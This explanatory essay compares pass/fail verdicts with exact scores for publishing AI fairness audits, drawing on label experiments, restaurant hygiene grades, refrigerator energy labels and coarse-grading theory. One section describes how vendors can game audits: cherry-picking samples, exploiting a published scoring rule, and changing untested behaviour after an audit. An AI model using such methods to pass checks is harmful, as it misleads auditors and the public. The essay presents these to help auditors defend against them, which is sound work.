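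These experiments tested whether a label makes people more trusting, not whether it helps them trust the right systems. Pfeuffer (2026) came closer in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, which showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants with a red, yellow or green light. Trust and intention to use the product rose with each level, so the colours conveyed degree even though nobody had told participants what separated the levels.

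Readers rated products with no label about the same as products with a yellow label, so a company that expects a red label has good reason to avoid the audit.

A label can also change people's opinion of a system with little effect on their behavior. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to agree with them. Warnings about this tendency lowered several measures of trust by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but had limited effect on how much the chatbot's advice swayed people.

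### Restaurants and refrigerators

Restaurant listings in San Francisco offer the closest thing to a direct comparison of a score and a verdict. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp began showing hygiene scores, purchase intentions fell by 12% for low-scoring restaurants relative to the rest. The researchers then helped add a warning that appeared only for restaurants below the same threshold, and intentions fell by a further 9%. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to get a second one. This is good evidence for printing a verdict beside the score, but the warning was probably easier to notice than the score, and a larger score might have had some of the same effect.

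Simple grades can also lead people to infer too much. Kang's *Effect of Information on Consumer Perception* found that New York restaurants with an A for hygiene had higher customer ratings for food, service and even decor, and that these ratings were more strongly associated with the letter grade than with the inspection score. Hygiene inspectors do not assess decor, so customers may have read too much into the grade, though the finding is only a correlation. Readers of an AI audit could similarly take a pass on bias to mean that a hiring tool picks good candidates.

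The best-known evidence that grades improve behaviour comes from Los Angeles County, which introduced hygiene cards for restaurant windows in 1998. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that inspection scores rose, customers paid more attention to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by an estimated 20%. This estimate encouraged other governments to adopt similar schemes.

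The apparent health benefit disappeared when Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, repeated the analysis with better methods and more than five times as much hospital data. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began, and its main cause was eggs, not restaurants. Illness would have fallen as the outbreak ended, even without grading.

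Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions and found reasons why easily understood grades might achieve so little. In San Diego, nearly every restaurant got an A. In New York, inspections were inconsistent, and a good score did not meaningfully predict whether a restaurant would be clean later. Ho also found that grading diverted inspectors from more serious hazards to disputes over grades. An AI regulator could face the same disputes if a single letter determined whether a vendor kept its customers.

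Refrigerator buyers in the United States can use both a score and a verdict. The mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the estimated running cost, while the voluntary ENERGY STAR label shows only that a model meets an efficiency requirement. Houde (2014), in *How Consumers Respond to Environmental Certification and the Value of Energy Information*, found three kinds of buyer. Some considered electricity costs and ignored the ENERGY STAR label, some would pay far more for the label than the energy savings were worth, and others responded to neither. He estimated the loss from buyers' imperfect information at $12 to $17 per refrigerator.

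The star therefore reached people who ignored running costs, but it also led some of them to overpay. If readers of AI audits are divided in the same way, a report needs both a verdict and a score, though some readers will still use only the verdict.

### Does stating the uncertainty put readers off?

Telling readers that a figure is uncertain may reduce their trust only slightly, which matters to auditors who might leave out confidence intervals for fear that readers will distrust the whole report. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some participants read a figure on a subject such as immigration with no mention of uncertainty, while others also saw a numerical range or a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain.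 People noticed the uncertainty, and the small drop in their trust in the figure and its source occurred mostly when the uncertainty was in words.

This suggests that an auditor can print a range such as "0.71 to 1.06" without losing much credibility, though readers may not know what to do with it. Many researchers don't report a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) examined 28 reports of fairness results and found that 21 gave a single figure with no measure of variability.

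Telling people about a tool's flaws may not stop them relying on it either. Rhue (2024), in *The Anchoring Effect, Algorithmic Fairness, and the Limits of Information Transparency*, studied people who labelled the emotions in photographs of faces. Some also saw scores from commercial emotion-recognition software, with information about how fair those scores were. These participants could still be drawn towards the software's scores and repeat its inconsistencies. An employer who has read a careful audit of a hiring tool may likewise find it hard to ignore the tool's rating of a candidate.

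### Why products gather at the pass mark

Suppose a regulator requires an impact ratio of at least 0.80, and three vendors have tools at 0.60, 0.79 and 0.85. The vendor at 0.79 can pass with a small improvement, so it will work hard on fairness. The vendor at 0.85 gains nothing by reaching 0.95. The vendor at 0.60 may decide that it can't pass and spend its money elsewhere. If buyers instead compared scores, each vendor would gain something from any improvement.

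Refrigerator makers behaved much as this reasoning predicts. In *Bunching with the Stars*, Houde (2022) compared the energy use of models sold in the United States with the legal maximum. To earn the star, a refrigerator had to use 10% less than the maximum until 2004, 15% less until 2008, and 20% less after that. Models clustered at the legal maximum and at the star requirement, and the second cluster moved each time the requirement did. Few models did better than the requirement unless the government had announced a stricter one. Manufacturers and retailers could charge 1% to 6% more for a refrigerator with a star.

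All this happened even though the law also required exact energy figures. When many buyers look only at the verdict, publishing the score beside it may therefore do little to stop companies from aiming for the pass mark.

Clustering is not necessarily bad. The share of models that barely met the legal maximum tended to shrink between revisions, as more manufacturers qualified for the star. The government could then raise the requirement. A regulator could do the same with a fairness threshold, as long as vendors meet it by improving their tools.

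### Changing the number without changing the system

A vendor may be able to improve an audit score without improving its tool, by choosing a favourable measure, comparison group or set of data. In earlier examples, changing either the measure or the comparison group was enough to reverse verdicts.

*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that a company which controls the audit sample can make it look representative and fair even when the full data are neither. A simple calculation shows how little skill this takes. Suppose a tool selects 40% of group A and 28% of group B, for a true ratio of 0.70, and the vendor must supply records for 500 people from each group. A random sample will show a ratio of at least 0.80 about 7% of the time. The vendor can keep drawing random samples and send the first one that passes:

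| People per group | Rule for a pass | Samples the vendor would need, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Measured ratio of at least 0.80 | About 15 |
| 500 | Whole 90% interval above 0.80 | More than 1,000 |
| 5,000 | Measured ratio of at least 0.80 | About 1 million |

The interval rule and a larger sample both offer some protection, and the paper calls a larger sample the most effective lever in practice. But a vendor can use a computer to draw a thousand samples in a moment and keep the most favorable one, or can pick individual records. It is much safer for the auditor to draw the sample herself from the full records.

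A company can also exploit a published scoring rule. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) studies a platform that knows how an auditor will score its recommendations and what threshold it must meet. Suppose the auditor's software gives a harmful video a score of 0.9 but gives an equally harmful re-edit 0.3. The platform can recommend the re-edit and pass the audit without reducing the harmful material viewers see. The auditor could prevent this by giving all versions of a video the same score, if she can recognise them.

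Even an honest audit can become out of date. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) examines how far a company can widen the gap between groups after an audit, for instance by keeping the same decisions for the profiles the auditor tested and changing the others. More queries reduced the possible manipulation but did not eliminate it. The experiments considered only limited sets of alternative models, and the theoretical worst case was larger.

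*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proposes that auditors spot suspicious answers by using independent information about how an honest system should behave. It also warns that a single audit can't catch changes made afterwards, so auditors would have to repeat the audit or monitor the system continuously.

None of these tricks is a reason to prefer verdicts, because a verdict based on a manipulated score is also manipulated. However, a company can work out from a published threshold how much manipulation it needs to pass. If there is no threshold and the company competes on its score, it has a reason to exaggerate the score as much as it can without getting caught.

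### How a pass can tell the public more than a score

*Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) shows that verdicts can leave the public better informed than scores, even though a verdict contains less information than the score behind it. This can happen because companies can often refuse to be graded. A mediocre company won't pay for a report that shows it is mediocre, but it might pay for a "pass" that better companies also receive.

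Suppose the quality of hiring tools is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each vendor knows its tool's quality, but buyers see only the audit report. If a tool has no report, buyers assume its quality is the average for tools without one. An audit costs as much as the vendor would lose if buyers' estimate of its tool fell by 40 points.

If auditors publish exact scores, only vendors with tools at 80 or above will apply. The other tools have an average quality of 40, so buyers assume that quality for each of them. A vendor with a tool at 80 gains 80 − 40 = 40 from an audit and just breaks even. A vendor with a tool at 70 would gain only 30, so it won't apply.

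Now suppose auditors publish only whether a tool reached 50. Buyers will assume that a tool with a pass is worth 75, the average from 50 to 100, and that one without a pass is worth 25. The gain of 50 is more than the cost of 40, so every vendor above the pass mark applies, including the one at 70.

A third scheme gives a plain pass to tools from 40 to 80 and publishes exact scores above that:

| What the auditor publishes | Tools that apply | Buyers' typical error |
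|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 80 to 100 | 20.7 points |
| Pass at 50 | 50 to 100 | 14.4 points |
| Pass at 40, exact score from 80 | 40 to 100 | 10.3 points |

The error is the square root of the average squared difference between a tool's true quality and the buyers' estimate, including tools that never applied. Verdicts give buyers less information about the best tools but much more about the middle of the market.

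Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that, under their assumptions, the most informative scheme is always either pass-or-fail verdicts or a pass combined with exact scores at the top, never exact scores for everyone. But in this example, pass-or-fail verdicts are more informative than exact scores only if an audit costs more than about 31 points. At a cost of 10 points, all tools above 20 would apply for exact scores, and the typical error would be 2.6 points, compared with 14.4 for a pass mark of 50.

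### Can AI companies refuse to be graded?

If the law can require every company to publish its exact score, the public sees them all and there is no longer a case for coarser grades. Existing environmental labels fit this pattern. Harbaugh and Rasmusen examined 174 voluntary labels in developed countries and found that only five gave exact grades or more than a few levels. All five mandatory labels gave fine or exact grades.

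New York's law on hiring tools is mandatory, so the theory gives the city no reason to replace impact ratios with verdicts. In practice, though, so few employers publish anything that the law works more like a voluntary scheme. A pass verdict might persuade some of them to publish, but better enforcement might do the same without giving up the scores. The theory fits better when developers of advanced models can choose whether to invite an outside auditor.

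Several other assumptions are doubtful for AI audits. The theory assumes that every company faces the same cost, but a company that publishes a low impact ratio also risks lawsuits. This probably strengthens the case for a plain pass, which would hide how low the ratio was. On the other hand, the theory assumes that vendors know their own quality and that auditors measure it perfectly. Neither is true for a vendor with a small sample, which may prefer to commission a private audit and publish only a good result, as some employers in New York appear to have done.

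Buyers must also be suspicious of a missing report, but Pfeuffer's participants treated unlabelled products as average. If buyers in the example assumed that every unaudited tool was worth 50, they would have to value a passing tool at 90 for a pass to repay the cost of the audit. The pass mark would have to rise to 80, and only a fifth of vendors would apply instead of half. With exact scores, only a tenth would apply. De Almeida and colleagues may have found more suspicion because they told participants that a system had not received a label. A public list of employers that have not posted an audit might have a similar effect.

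Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurants choose whether to take part in a scheme that graded them from A to D. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues) found that only 58% of inspections led to a published grade. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to publish, as the theory predicts. But among restaurants with an A, those with better inspection results published less often than those with weaker ones. The study's preferred explanation is that the best restaurants withheld their grades partly to show that they did not need them. A famous AI developer might skip a voluntary audit for the same reason.

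The theory also treats quality as fixed, but the refrigerator makers redesigned their products to meet the requirement. A plain pass could attract more AI vendors at first and then give them little reason to improve beyond the pass mark. Publishing exact scores for the best tools, as in the third scheme, would give some of them a reason to keep improving, but only those close enough to the top to earn a published score.
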